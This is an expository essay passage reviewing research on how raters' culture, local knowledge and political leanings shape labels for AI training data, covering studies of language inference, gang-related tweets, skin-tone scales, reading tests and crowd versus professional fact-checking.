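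Reimer and colleagues cite a 2017 poll in which 11% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats thought it was appropriate for Black American athletes to kneel during the national anthem to protest against police violence. Both sides could agree that the athletes had knelt, because "knelt" only describes a posture. A question about whether they had "disrupted" the anthem would have looked just as factual on a rater's form, but the answers would probably have split by party, much as they did on appropriateness.

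## Cultural background and what a text or image is taken to say

Raters also rely on background knowledge to answer questions that have nothing to do with protests or parties. SNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs for training and testing language models, includes a caption about a boy outdoors who hits a ball with a bat while others watch. According to the official label, it follows that the boy is playing in a baseball game, although the caption doesn't mention a sport. An American and an Indian reader can both understand every word, but the American will probably think of baseball and the Indian of cricket.

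Labels for what a text means depend partly on the rater, because readers supply part of the meaning. A rater may lack context that the writer took for granted, fill a gap with a different assumption, define a category differently, or not know the dialect. Developers usually treat these labels as objective because they concern a text's meaning rather than its quality.

### Gaps that readers fill in

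Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, studied default assumptions by comparing readers in the United States and India. In natural language inference, a rater reads a premise and a hypothesis, then reports whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The researchers collected social norms, many of which differ between the two countries, and used ChatGPT to turn most of them into short texts, which they edited by hand. They recruited 125 workers in the US and 35 in India through Mechanical Turk to label about 2,700 pairs. These are some of their examples, slightly shortened:

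| Premise | Hypothesis | Usual assumption in the US | Usual assumption in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy hits a ball with a bat | He is playing baseball | The bat-and-ball game is baseball | The bat-and-ball game is cricket |
| A customer left the waiter a tip | The customer was satisfied with excellent service | Tipping is customary | Tipping is optional |
| Wash your hand and the spoon, as you eat the rice dish with it | "It" is the hand | People eat rice with utensils | People eat rice with their hands |
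| Mona was the bride and Pia her bridesmaid, so she did not wear white | "She" is Mona | Brides wear white | Brides wear bright colours |

Readers can reach different conclusions from the tip without being biased. Suppose that 95% of satisfied diners and 80% of dissatisfied diners leave a tip in one country, while in another the figures are 50% and 10%. A reader who starts with even odds should be 54% sure that a tipper in the first country was satisfied, but 83% sure in the second. The answers differ because a tip is stronger evidence of satisfaction in the second country, and the premise doesn't specify the country.

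Huang and Yang took a majority vote within each group and set aside the 30% of pairs on which neither group reached strong agreement. The two groups gave different labels to about 30% of the rest. The researchers looked for norms on which the countries differ, so this figure doesn't show how often Americans and Indians read ordinary text differently. They also replaced "definitely true" on the rating scale with "very likely true", because under a strict standard raters might have marked most pairs as open. A strict reader in either country could say that the boy might be playing anything. But a rater who checks whether a chatbot's summary is faithful to a text also has to decide how much to read into the text.

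Ordinary ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Among 50 premises whose ambiguity cultural knowledge can't resolve, the labels varied on only five, so the 10% rate is rough. Some raters also gave firm answers about hypotheses unrelated to the premise, apparently because the hypothesis alone brought a strong convention to mind. Majority voting within each country removed most of these answers.

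Location is a crude measure of culture, as Huang and Yang acknowledge, and 35 workers can't represent India. Workers in the same country often disagreed too. Their agreement about which hypotheses followed from the premise was 0.58 in the US and 0.51 in India, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*. Earlier experiments on how listeners work out what a speaker is referring to often leave the speakers and listeners unidentified, although people's backgrounds affect what they assume a speaker means.

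### Local knowledge

Neither the baseball reader nor the cricket reader is better informed about the boy. In other cases, one group knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared how four people labelled 1,851 tweets with images. The tweets came from an online network around a teenage Chicago gang member who died in 2014. The researchers wanted to train a system to detect aggression and loss (grief) among young people involved with gangs. A local violence prevention organisation chose two of the raters, both African American adults, for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. The other two were social work graduate students, one African American and one White. Before labelling, the students learned about local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing Twitter users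 from the dataset, and practised on 100 posts.

The table gives the share of tweets to which each rater applied each label.

| Rater | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community rater 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community rater 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |

The community raters' and students' labels correlated closely for loss (0.84) and substance use (0.78), but much less for aggression (0.38). The two groups disagreed about aggression on 19% of tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the community raters reported aggression and the students did not.

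Conflicts were more than twice as common, at about 42%, when the picture contained a hand gesture. In interviews, the community raters distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. They also recognised the people in one drawing as dead local rappers, and a handmade card as the kind people send from prison.

Local knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community raters might have reported aggression on weaker evidence because missing a real threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have worried about reinforcing stereotypes. Both motives concern the consequences of a mistake, so they could produce different labels even if everyone understood the tweets the same way. The gestures are better evidence of a difference in knowledge, because they had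 no detectable effect on the students' aggression labels. A general reluctance to report aggression explains this less well, since a visible handgun did lead at least one student to report it.

A routine check of how often raters agree could have favoured the students, the less informed pair, because they gave conflicting aggression labels to only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the community raters. But the students agreed so often largely because both rarely reported aggression, and their labels correlated at only 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the community raters. Patton and colleagues point out that adding raters without local knowledge would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

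Unfamiliar spelling and dialect also confused the students, who sometimes misunderstood "asl", which these Twitter users wrote for "as hell". Only seven tweets contained it, but the students' substance-use labels conflicted on more than half of them. Similar misreadings could affect ratings of offence.

Raters who share a language may still lack each other's context. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, a 2025 study of how news stories are framed in different countries, a Portuguese and a Brazilian rater labelled Brazilian articles. The Portuguese rater sometimes had to look up acronyms such as STF (Supremo Tribunal Federal), while the Brazilian often had a deeper understanding of an event's causes and likely consequences. Raters can at least notice when they don't know an acronym, but they have no such warning when a meaningful hand gesture looks like an ordinary pose.

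Some rating forms let raters say that they don't understand an item. Without that option, a developer can't tell a guess from an informed answer. *D3CODE* (2024), a cross-cultural study of offensive language, offered the option "I don't understand this message". Men and people aged 50 or younger were generally less likely to choose it. They may have understood more messages or been less willing to admit confusion.

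Replacing human raters with models may also lose local knowledge. *JuICE* (2026) tested how well AI judges find cultural errors in chatbots' answers. Human raters noticed a broader range of implicit and culturally situated problems than the AI judges, which focused more on explicit language mistakes and cultural inaccuracies.

### Where one category ends and another begins

Raters with the same information may still categorize what they see differently. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) studied the Monk Skin Tone scale in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. Raters using the scale match a person's skin to one of ten shades, and developers use such labels to check whether image systems work equally well for people with light and dark skin. The researchers assembled 1,515 images of 19 people, and Ellis Monk, who created the scale, approved the reference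 labels.

Five professional photographers in India and five in the US labelled some of the images. For one person pictured, the Indian photographers tended to choose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans shades 5 to 7. But the groups differed reliably on only three images, and with at least 36 images to compare, one or two such differences could easily be due to chance.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence. Trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled the full set, with five people in each country judging every image. Their labels differed reliably by region. The researchers found regional differences again in about 87,000 faces from everyday photographs, but with that many faces, even a small difference would be statistically reliable. In every region, the typical label was on average less than one shade from Monk's, which limits how large the regional differences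 can be. The median of all the regions' labels was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

Raters in the same region agreed closely, with reliability scores between 0.86 and 0.94 out of 1. These scores don't show that a developer who hires in only one country will get accurate labels, because they mainly reflect how well raters distinguish light skin from dark. If the people in the images span the ten shades evenly, a score of 0.9 allows a typical error of about one shade. A whole region could also label everyone one shade too light without lowering its score.

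It is less clear what would make a skin-tone label wrong. Lighting affects pixel measurements, so they can't simply replace human judgment. Monk's labels show how he meant people to use the scale, so a rater who disagrees with him is more like someone who misapplied a convention than someone who missed an event. The rater's purpose also matters. In a pilot, dermatologists were more likely than photographers to try to judge the skin beneath a person's clothes, which would make sense in a clinic.

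Raters' worldviews, as distinct from their regions, may also affect these labels. Schumann and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Eugene Caruso and two colleagues in which partisanship influenced how people perceived the skin tone of biracial political candidates.

Languages divide up objects differently too. In *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) used images that Hindi speakers had described aloud to find Hindi equivalents of English words. In their dictionary, both *sadak* (a road) and *gali* (an alley) count as matches for "road". A careful rater asked whether a picture of an alley shows a road could reasonably answer either way.

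People also differ in what they choose to mention when they describe something. A speaker who describes a street without mentioning a parked car hasn't denied that the car is there. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) offers a way to compare captions by grouping their nouns under broad headings such as furniture, food and conveyance. If speakers of two languages mention conveyances equally often but one group prefers "truck" and the other "car", they differ in naming. If one group mentions furniture far more often, the difference may lie in what they notice or think worth describing. Neither pattern shows that the groups would disagree if asked directly whether the picture contained a chair.

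### Scores on a reading test

People's scores on questions about the content of a passage also vary with their backgrounds, even though such questions seem more objective. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 Americans, using samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks: answering reading comprehension questions, rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments, rating the politeness of emails, and rewriting emails to sound more polite.

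In the reading task, 459 people each received ten questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, and highlighted the words in a passage that answered each one. Of the 1,000 questions in the sample, 305 had no answer in the passage. Pei and Jurgens scored each response with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of highlighted words that belong to the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer that the rater highlighted:

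$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the reference answer is "Paris" and a rater highlights "Paris in 1951", precision is one third, recall is 1, and the score is 0.5, even though the rater found the right part of the text.

For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Pei and Jurgens estimated how results varied with each characteristic, controlling for the others and for the item. Their baseline is an Asian man aged 18 to 25 with a high school education, with a predicted reading score of 0.580 and a predicted offensiveness rating of 1.998. The table shows how much these predictions change for someone who differs from him in one respect. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

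| Characteristic | Reading score (0 to 1) | Offensiveness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.092 | +0.184 |
| Hispanic | −0.149 | −0.405 |
| White | −0.062 | −0.104 |
| Woman | −0.031 | −0.022* |
| Non-binary | +0.008* | −0.235 |
| Aged 25–29 | +0.012* | −0.185 |
| Aged 50–54 | +0.116 | −0.141 |
| Aged 60–64 | +0.002* | +0.309 |
| Aged over 65 | +0.008* | +0.117 |
| College degree | +0.027* | −0.015* |
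| Graduate degree | +0.060 | +0.052* |

The choice of baseline affects how large the gaps look. Black raters scored 0.092 below Asian raters on reading but only 0.030 below White raters. Reading scores were highest among people in their early fifties and roughly at the baseline among those over 60.

These gaps are poor evidence that worldview affects how people read, because the analysis didn't measure worldview and there are more ordinary explanations. Pei and Jurgens note that the racial differences largely mirror known inequalities in American education. They also cite research in which reading ability rose moderately with age and people whose jobs involved reading understood texts better. They couldn't test these explanations directly. Controlling for a person's highest qualification doesn't rule out differences in schooling, because two people with the same diploma may have attended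 very different schools.

Familiarity with the task might matter as well. When Pei and Jurgens inspected a sample of errors, they found that raters could mostly identify the correct answer but sometimes highlighted too much text. Someone who had done similar tasks might have learned to select only the essential words, and would then get a higher F1 score than a newcomer who understood the passage equally well.

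The scores can't show whether a group shares a distinctive reading of a passage. Twenty people who give twenty different wrong answers may have the same average score as twenty who all give the same wrong answer. Only the second pattern would suggest that the group perceives the passage differently from other groups. To test for this, researchers would need to check whether people with similar backgrounds repeatedly chose the same wrong answer.

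Some of the raters' supposed errors were correct answers. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 responses with imperfect scores and found eight in which the crowd workers were right and SQuAD's reference answer was wrong, plus two in which both were wrong. They also write that the reference was "only correct" in 12 cases, which probably means that it alone was correct, because otherwise their counts leave 28 cases unexplained. All 50 responses disagreed with the reference, so SQuAD's overall error rate could be much lower than one in five. Still, a developer who scored raters against this reference would have penalised some of them for correct answers.

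The offensiveness ratings are value judgments, so groups can differ without anyone misreading a comment. Some of the differences may also come from how raters use the scale rather than from their views of offence. Black raters gave higher offensiveness ratings than Asian raters, but in the separate politeness task they also gave higher politeness ratings (by 0.192 on a five-point scale). A tendency to choose higher numbers could account for part of both results.

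Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the comments' original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They infer that the original raters were probably White. But a sample that matches the US population contains far more White than Black or Asian people, so White raters' averages would be less noisy and correlate better with the original scores even if all the groups had the same views.

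### Guessing an author's politics

In *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) recorded the politics of 158 American workers and showed them pairs of Reddit posts that mentioned the same politician, organisation or other political subject. For each pair, the workers chose the post more likely to come from a left-leaning author, or from a right-leaning one. The question is factual, but nobody in the experiment could be certain of the answer. The researchers estimated each author's politics from the Reddit forums they used, and treated those estimates as a rough basis for comparison. A rater who checks whether a chatbot has correctly described somebody's political position has to make similar inferences.

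Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). It was only slightly higher among left-leaning raters (0.43), and lower among right-leaning (0.37) and centrist raters (0.33). Raters who used Reddit or followed election news agreed with one another a little more than those who didn't. Shen and Rosé suggest that familiarity with political discussion on Reddit makes people's judgments more consistent. But the differences are small, and raters who share a misconception can also be consistent.

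Sharing a political outlook therefore did little to make raters agree. Yet when the researchers compared groups' majority answers, left-leaning and right-leaning raters differed on more questions than any other two groups. They disagreed most often about posts that mentioned prominent subjects with strong ties to one party, such as Joe Biden or Nancy Pelosi.

Raters were also less likely to attribute openly abusive posts about the other side to someone who shared their politics. Right-leaning raters, for example, were less likely than liberals to think that a post calling Biden a "pedophile" came from the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that raters may have wanted to present themselves favorably. Experience could produce the same result, because a conservative may know many conservatives who never talk like that. As with the protest videos, the labels don't distinguish group loyalty from different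 prior beliefs.

### When more information settles the question

Giving raters the relevant facts is one way to find out whether they disagree because some lack knowledge. A Portuguese rater can learn what the STF is. A reader who learns that the boy with the bat lives in Mumbai will probably change their answer from baseball to cricket. If raters still disagree when they all have the facts, the question may have no single answer or may need clearer wording.

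SNLI's captions describe real photographs, so Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) could run a test of this kind in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. They chose 225 caption-and-statement pairs in which, according to the original label, the caption left open whether the statement was true. Five people judged each statement against the caption and later against the photograph. The researchers didn't compare raters by culture, so the results concern disagreement in general.

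For 27 statements, the raters agreed unanimously both times but changed their answer when they saw the photograph, which evidently supplied something the caption left out. Overall, though, the photographs didn't reduce disagreement. It fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Photographs contain more information than captions, which also gives people more to interpret.

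Raters were fairly confident even when they disagreed. When they split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was 4.76 out of 6, compared with 5.41 when they were unanimous. A developer who looked only for hesitant raters would miss many of these disagreements.

Matching labels can also hide differences. Riedler and colleagues examined 850 pairs of explanations for the statements whose pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs, a rater had kept the same label but given a different reason. *CulturalFrames*, a 2025 study of AI-generated images, found a few cases where raters noticed different problems in the same picture. For example, two raters could give a picture of a Brazilian Good Friday meal the same score, one marking it down because of the fish and the other because of the people.

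Some projects try to distinguish ignorance from cultural variation in their instructions. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) sorts conflicting pairs of answers into cultural discrepancies, which could both be true in different contexts, and contradictions, which could not both be true under any circumstances. This works well for general claims, such as whether people tip waiters, but badly for particular events. "The boy was playing baseball" and "the boy was playing cricket" could each be true of some boy, but not of the same boy in a single photograph. Raters who apply the rule loosely could classify an ordinary mistake as a cultural difference.

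Another approach is to identify questions that need local knowledge before choosing who will answer them. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), native speakers with professional language expertise marked whether test questions required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. The three Danish raters were unanimous on 84% of items, but their Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.25. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which was high because the raters marked almost every item as culturally sensitive. A developer who discarded the labels because of the low kappa would lose judgments that were mostly unanimous.

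## Judging whether political claims are true

Raters who check political claims usually don't have the relevant evidence in front of them, unlike most of the raters described so far, who had a clip, a picture or a passage to judge from. Someone asked whether a tax cut created a million jobs has to rely on what they already believe and whom they trust, unless they look for evidence. Most of the research on this uses news articles and politicians' statements rather than AI answers, because social media companies wanted to know whether paid members of the public could do some of the work of professional fact-checkers.

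### Truth scales and yardsticks

In most of these experiments, researchers ask raters to place an article on a scale instead of labeling it true or false. They do this because an article may contain nine accurate claims and one false one, or may mislead readers with a loaded question while making no false claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses six levels from "true" to "pants on fire". Other projects use numbers from 1 to 7, or from 0 to 100.

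A majority vote discards more information about the ratings when the scale is finer. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a statement that six raters call "false" and four call "pants on fire". The majority label is "false", as it would be if the other four had called the statement true. Averaging the scores distinguishes the two cases, and in the paper's data averages matched experts' verdicts better than majority votes did.

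Researchers in this area usually use experts' verdicts as the standard, but experts disagree too. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three professional fact-checkers, who spent up to half an hour on each of 207 articles. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) for only 49% of the articles. The average correlation between their more detailed accuracy scores was .62 overall, .69 for non-political articles and .56 for political ones. A rater who disagrees with one fact-checker about a political article may therefore agree with another.

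### The same articles, rated by liberals and conservatives

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct evidence in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk and asked about their party and ideology. They classified people who leaned both liberal and Democratic as liberals, people who leaned both conservative and Republican as conservatives, and everyone else as moderates. Eighteen raters from each group scored each of about 370 news articles from 1 to 7, where 1 meant that the article wasn't misleading and 7 meant that it was false or as misleading as possible.

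The researchers ran the exercise three times with different workers. In the first version, raters only opened the article and skimmed it. In the second, they also searched the web for evidence and pasted in the best link they found. In the third, they did no searching but reviewed up to four links found by raters in the second: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall.

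To measure partisan disagreement, Resnick and colleagues averaged the liberals' and the conservatives' ratings of each article separately, then correlated the two sets of averages. Facebook supplied one collection of articles, which its systems had flagged as worth fact-checking. The other collection contained popular articles from both mainstream and low-quality news sites.

| Articles | No research | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
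|---|---|---|---|
| All | .82 | .88 | .90 |
| First collection, political | .69 | .81 | .79 |
| First collection, non-political | .90 | .93 | .98 |
| Second collection | .83 | .83 | .85 |
| Second collection, fringe sites only | .69 | .73 | .79 |

Liberals and conservatives ranked the articles in a broadly similar order even without research, and they disagreed most about politics. On the political articles in the first collection, the two groups' averages had a correlation of .69 without research, so the liberals' averages accounted for about 48% of the variation in the conservatives'. After searching, they accounted for about 66%. With only 109 of these articles, the .69 is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from .58 to .78. The increase in correlation across all the articles is more certain. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their articles, searching raised the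 correlation in 99.8% of the samples.

In the second collection, research hardly changed the correlation between the two sides' ratings. Both sides may already be able to tell a mainstream news site from a fringe one, so the correlation was high to begin with and had less room to rise. Among the 98 articles from fringe sites, the correlation started at .69, as it did for the political articles, and rose to .79 when raters reviewed links.

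These correlations don't measure whether one group gives higher ratings overall. If conservatives rated every article one point more misleading than liberals did, the correlation would be 1. But a developer who removed everything rated above 4 would remove different articles depending on whether they had hired conservatives or liberals.

Politics also explains only a minor part of the disagreement between individual raters. Among workers who had searched for evidence, the ratings of two random individuals correlated at only .47, whereas the average ratings of two random groups of 18 correlated at .94. Most of the disagreement between two workers must therefore have come from haste, distraction, personal quirks and other things that averaging removes. The average ratings of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at .88 rather than .94, so a smaller, political difference remained after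 averaging. Labels from a single rater, like most of InstructGPT's, reflect both the individual differences and the political ones.

Searching may not explain all of the improvement. About 41% of workers assigned to the version without research passed the qualification stage, compared with 28% of those assigned to search, who faced longer instructions and a harder task. The searchers who remained may therefore have been more diligent. Searchers also rated the articles weeks or months after publication, which gave other outlets time to correct the false ones. Resnick and colleagues accept both points, and add that if platforms came to rely on such searches, people who spread false stories could plant supporting pages for raters to find.

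### How many raters match a journalist

Liberals and conservatives can agree and both be wrong, so Resnick and colleagues also compared the workers with four journalists. All four had just finished a selective fellowship for mid-career journalists, and they searched for evidence before rating. The correlation between two journalists' ratings averaged .65. The researchers then worked out how many workers' ratings they had to average to predict a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist's ratings did. A fractional answer such as 3.5 means using three workers for half the articles and four for the other half.

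| Articles and panel | No research | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles: liberals | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| All articles: conservatives | over 18 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| All articles: everyone | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Political, first collection: liberals | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Political, first collection: conservatives | over 18 | over 18 | over 18 |
| Political, first collection: everyone | 5.8 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

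Across all articles, searching helped conservatives a great deal. A panel of 18 conservatives who didn't search couldn't match one journalist, but a panel of five or six who searched could. Larger mixed panels did better still, and one with about 15 searchers predicted a journalist's ratings as well as the average of three other journalists did.

Workers who reviewed other people's links never reached that level, even in panels of 54, although they agreed with one another more than the searchers did. Resnick and colleagues suspect that seeing the same links led them to make the same mistakes, which a larger panel can't average out. A developer who chose between the two procedures by agreement between raters, or between political parties, would have picked the one that matched the journalists' judgments less well.

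The results for political articles are harder to interpret because research brought liberals and conservatives closer to each other but did little to bring raters closer to the journalists. A single rater's correlation with a journalist was .42 without research, .43 after searching and .42 after reviewing links. If anything, liberals needed slightly larger panels to match one journalist after research, and a panel of 18 conservatives never matched one. It is therefore unclear from these figures whether research moved the two sides closer to the truth.

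### Do the journalists lean too?

A sceptic could argue that the conservatives' poor results mainly reflect the journalists' own political leanings. For example, suppose two articles both deserve a 4 for misleadingness, but one flatters the left and the other flatters the right. Liberals rate them 3 and 5, while conservatives rate them 5 and 3, so both groups are equally wrong. If journalists share the liberals' leanings and also answer 3 and 5, liberals will match the journalists exactly, while conservatives will differ from them by two points on each article.

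Resnick and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They describe each rating as a sum:

$$\text{judgment} = \text{truth} + \text{group offset} + \text{individual noise}.$$

The group offset is the error that a whole group shares on a given article, and it can come from ideology or from a lack of expertise. Averaging more raters from the same group reduces the noise but not the offset. Nobody observes the truth term directly, so it's impossible to tell from the data which group's offset is larger. The researchers concede that if ideology explains the liberals' offset, the journalists must share some of it, because their ratings were closer to the liberals'. If the liberals' errors come from a lack of expertise instead, the similarity in ratings isn't evidence of bias.

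Resnick and colleagues repeated their analysis of the first collection using the three fact-checkers whom Allen and colleagues had hired. Among raters who had done no research, liberals needed 4.7 people to match one of these fact-checkers, compared with 3.9 to match one of the original journalists. Conservatives needed about 8 to match a fact-checker, whereas 18 had not been enough to match a journalist. If the fact-checkers were simply easier to match, both groups should have needed fewer people. The conservatives' apparent deficit therefore depends partly on which professionals set the standard, though it didn't disappear. With only four journalists and three fact-checkers, one unusual person could account for much of the change. The fact-checkers also answered somewhat different questions, including how objective and unbiased each article was.

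In their experiment, Allen and colleagues found that Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did even on non-political articles, where a fact-checker's party loyalty should have little effect. This makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to partisan fact-checkers, but doesn't rule it out, because Facebook's software decided which articles counted as political and a story about health can divide the parties too. Allen and colleagues advise caution because their sample wasn't nationally representative.

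The broader literature on fact-checkers doesn't settle the matter. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, a 2023 comparison of PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org, warns that human error and bias can affect verdicts, and recommends that fact-checkers publish estimates of their reliability. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that fact-checkers who review the same claim usually agree. Its own experiment used only false headlines that both a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning or centrist one had debunked.

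A standard based on agreement among fact-checkers is much harder to dismiss as partisan, and the 216 participants seem to have taken it seriously. They believed the false headlines less after a warning, whether the fact-checker was labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. But the standard leaves out every claim on which the fact-checkers disagree, and raters probably disagree on many of those too.

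Stein and colleagues got around the problem another way, by testing people on social science findings instead of relying on fact-checkers. Partisans still misjudged facts in their own side's favour, which journalists' political leanings can't explain. But the journalist comparisons can't establish which side does this more.

### Party, ideology and liking the speaker

The size of the political gap also depends on how researchers measure politics. Roitero and colleagues had about 600 American workers judge 180 statements. PolitiFact had checked 120 of them, all by US politicians, and the Australian broadcaster ABC had checked the other 60, all by Australian politicians. Each statement appeared with the speaker's name and the year. Workers had to support their answers with a link from a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own pages.

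Workers agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha between .07 and .13 whichever scale they used. But their average ratings separated true statements from false ones fairly well once the researchers merged neighbouring levels. Workers couldn't reliably tell PolitiFact's "false" from its "pants on fire", which differ largely in how outrageous the falsehood is.

The researchers scored each worker on discernment, meaning how much higher the worker rated true statements than false ones, relative to other workers. Scores differed by ideology, with liberals averaging 0.25 and conservatives −0.21, and by support for a wall on the US southern border, with opponents averaging 0.17 and supporters −0.38. Individual scores varied so much that a randomly chosen liberal would outscore a randomly chosen conservative only about 59% of the time. Scores didn't differ detectably by party, but fewer than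 a quarter of the workers favoured the Republican Party, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

Roitero and colleagues treat the wall question as a sign of people's "implicit" politics, because a 2019 survey had found the parties almost completely divided on it. *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on this. Its 302 workers judged the same 180 statements. Of these workers, 53% were Democrats and 53% supported the wall. Even if every non-Democrat supported it, about 6% of the sample must have been Democrats who did too. Support for the wall evidently doesn't identify Republicans, at least among crowd workers.

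In the same study, Draws and colleagues first explored data from 200 earlier workers and found that Republicans and very conservative workers overrated the truth of statements more than others did. They then wrote down their predictions and collected new data to test them. In the new data, they found no detectable effect of a worker's party and no clear tendency for workers to favour statements from their own party ($p = .11$).

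The more workers liked a politician, the more they overrated the truth of that politician's statements ($r = .25$). This needn't conflict with the null result for party, because a Republican can dislike a particular Republican senator, and few American workers would have had loyalties to Australian parties. The relationship is fairly weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since workers may have come to like a speaker because they believed the statement.

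Draws and colleagues recommend hiding the speaker's identity where possible. That would be easy, but it won't work for a claim like "I never voted for that bill", which nobody can check without knowing who said it. They also found that more confident workers were less accurate, and so were workers with a stronger belief in science, contrary to their prediction.

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis revised in 2025, covers these two experiments and several others. It concludes that non-experts' judgments often align with those of experts, and that workers improve with experience. Because the thesis includes the same experiments, on the same 180 statements, it doesn't independently confirm either. Together, the results give a developer little reason to think that recording raters' party would be enough to find politically slanted labels. *They Saw a Protest* suggested the same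 for video.

### Why two studies of crowds disagreed

Two studies from 2021 reached opposite conclusions about whether ordinary people can replace fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues showed 1,128 workers only the headline and first sentence of each article, plus the publisher's name for some workers, and averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When workers saw the publisher's name, the average rating from a crowd of 22 correlated with the fact-checkers' average at .66. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at only .62, so the crowd seemed to have done better than the fact-checkers.

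*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that crowds fell short of professional fact-checkers. Members of the public and fact-checkers judged 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two members of the same team, reports that ordinary crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, whether or not the crowds were politically balanced. A single fact-checker matched the others' verdict 73% of the time. Combining the crowd's answers with machine learning brought the best crowds to 68%, compared with 69% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

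Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies kept score. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with one other. An average is an easier target, because the individual fact-checkers' quirks partly cancel out. If fact-checkers are equally reliable and correlate with one another at $\rho$, a crowd that correlates with one of them at $r_1$ will correlate with the average of $n$ of them at

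$$r_n = r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

With three fact-checkers and $\rho = .62$, the square root is about 1.16. The crowd's correlation of .66 with the fact-checkers' average therefore corresponds to about .57 with a single fact-checker, which is close to but below the .62 between fact-checkers. Resnick and colleagues note that an appendix to Allen and colleagues' own paper supports the same conclusion.

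The evidence against crowds is also weaker than it looks. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 articles, a gap between 62% and 69% could easily be due to chance. The ten-point gap that Sanderson and Tucker report for simple votes is harder to dismiss as chance, though it comes from a small number of articles.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest three further reasons for the difference: their articles came only from low-quality sites, their raters saw whole articles instead of headlines, and many of the stories were too new for anyone to have checked. Resnick and colleagues reused articles from both studies, so their data help to separate these explanations. Reading the whole article doesn't seem to be the problem, since their raters read whole articles and performed well overall. The type of article matters more. On the fringe-site articles, raters who did no research needed a panel of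 16 or 17 to match one journalist, while those who searched needed about four.

That leaves timing, which Resnick and colleagues couldn't test because they collected all their ratings later. It probably matters, since a search helps little before anyone has published a correction. A developer who asks raters to check an AI's answer about this morning's news will probably get results more like those of Godel and colleagues.

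Allen and colleagues also found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than an evenly mixed crowd of the same size. Leaving Republicans out when hiring raters would therefore gain little, and it would tie the labels more closely to the judgments of fact-checkers, whom many people distrust. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers are biased.

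However, Allen and colleagues' balanced crowd relies on a peculiarity of American politics. The two parties are about the same size, so their supporters' errors may cancel out. Where a large majority holds a false belief about a small minority, a representative crowd would endorse it. Allen and colleagues say that crowd methods still have to solve this problem.

In 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies, finds that community systems are faster but that people generally trust professionals more.

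### Slant and accuracy in chatbots' answers

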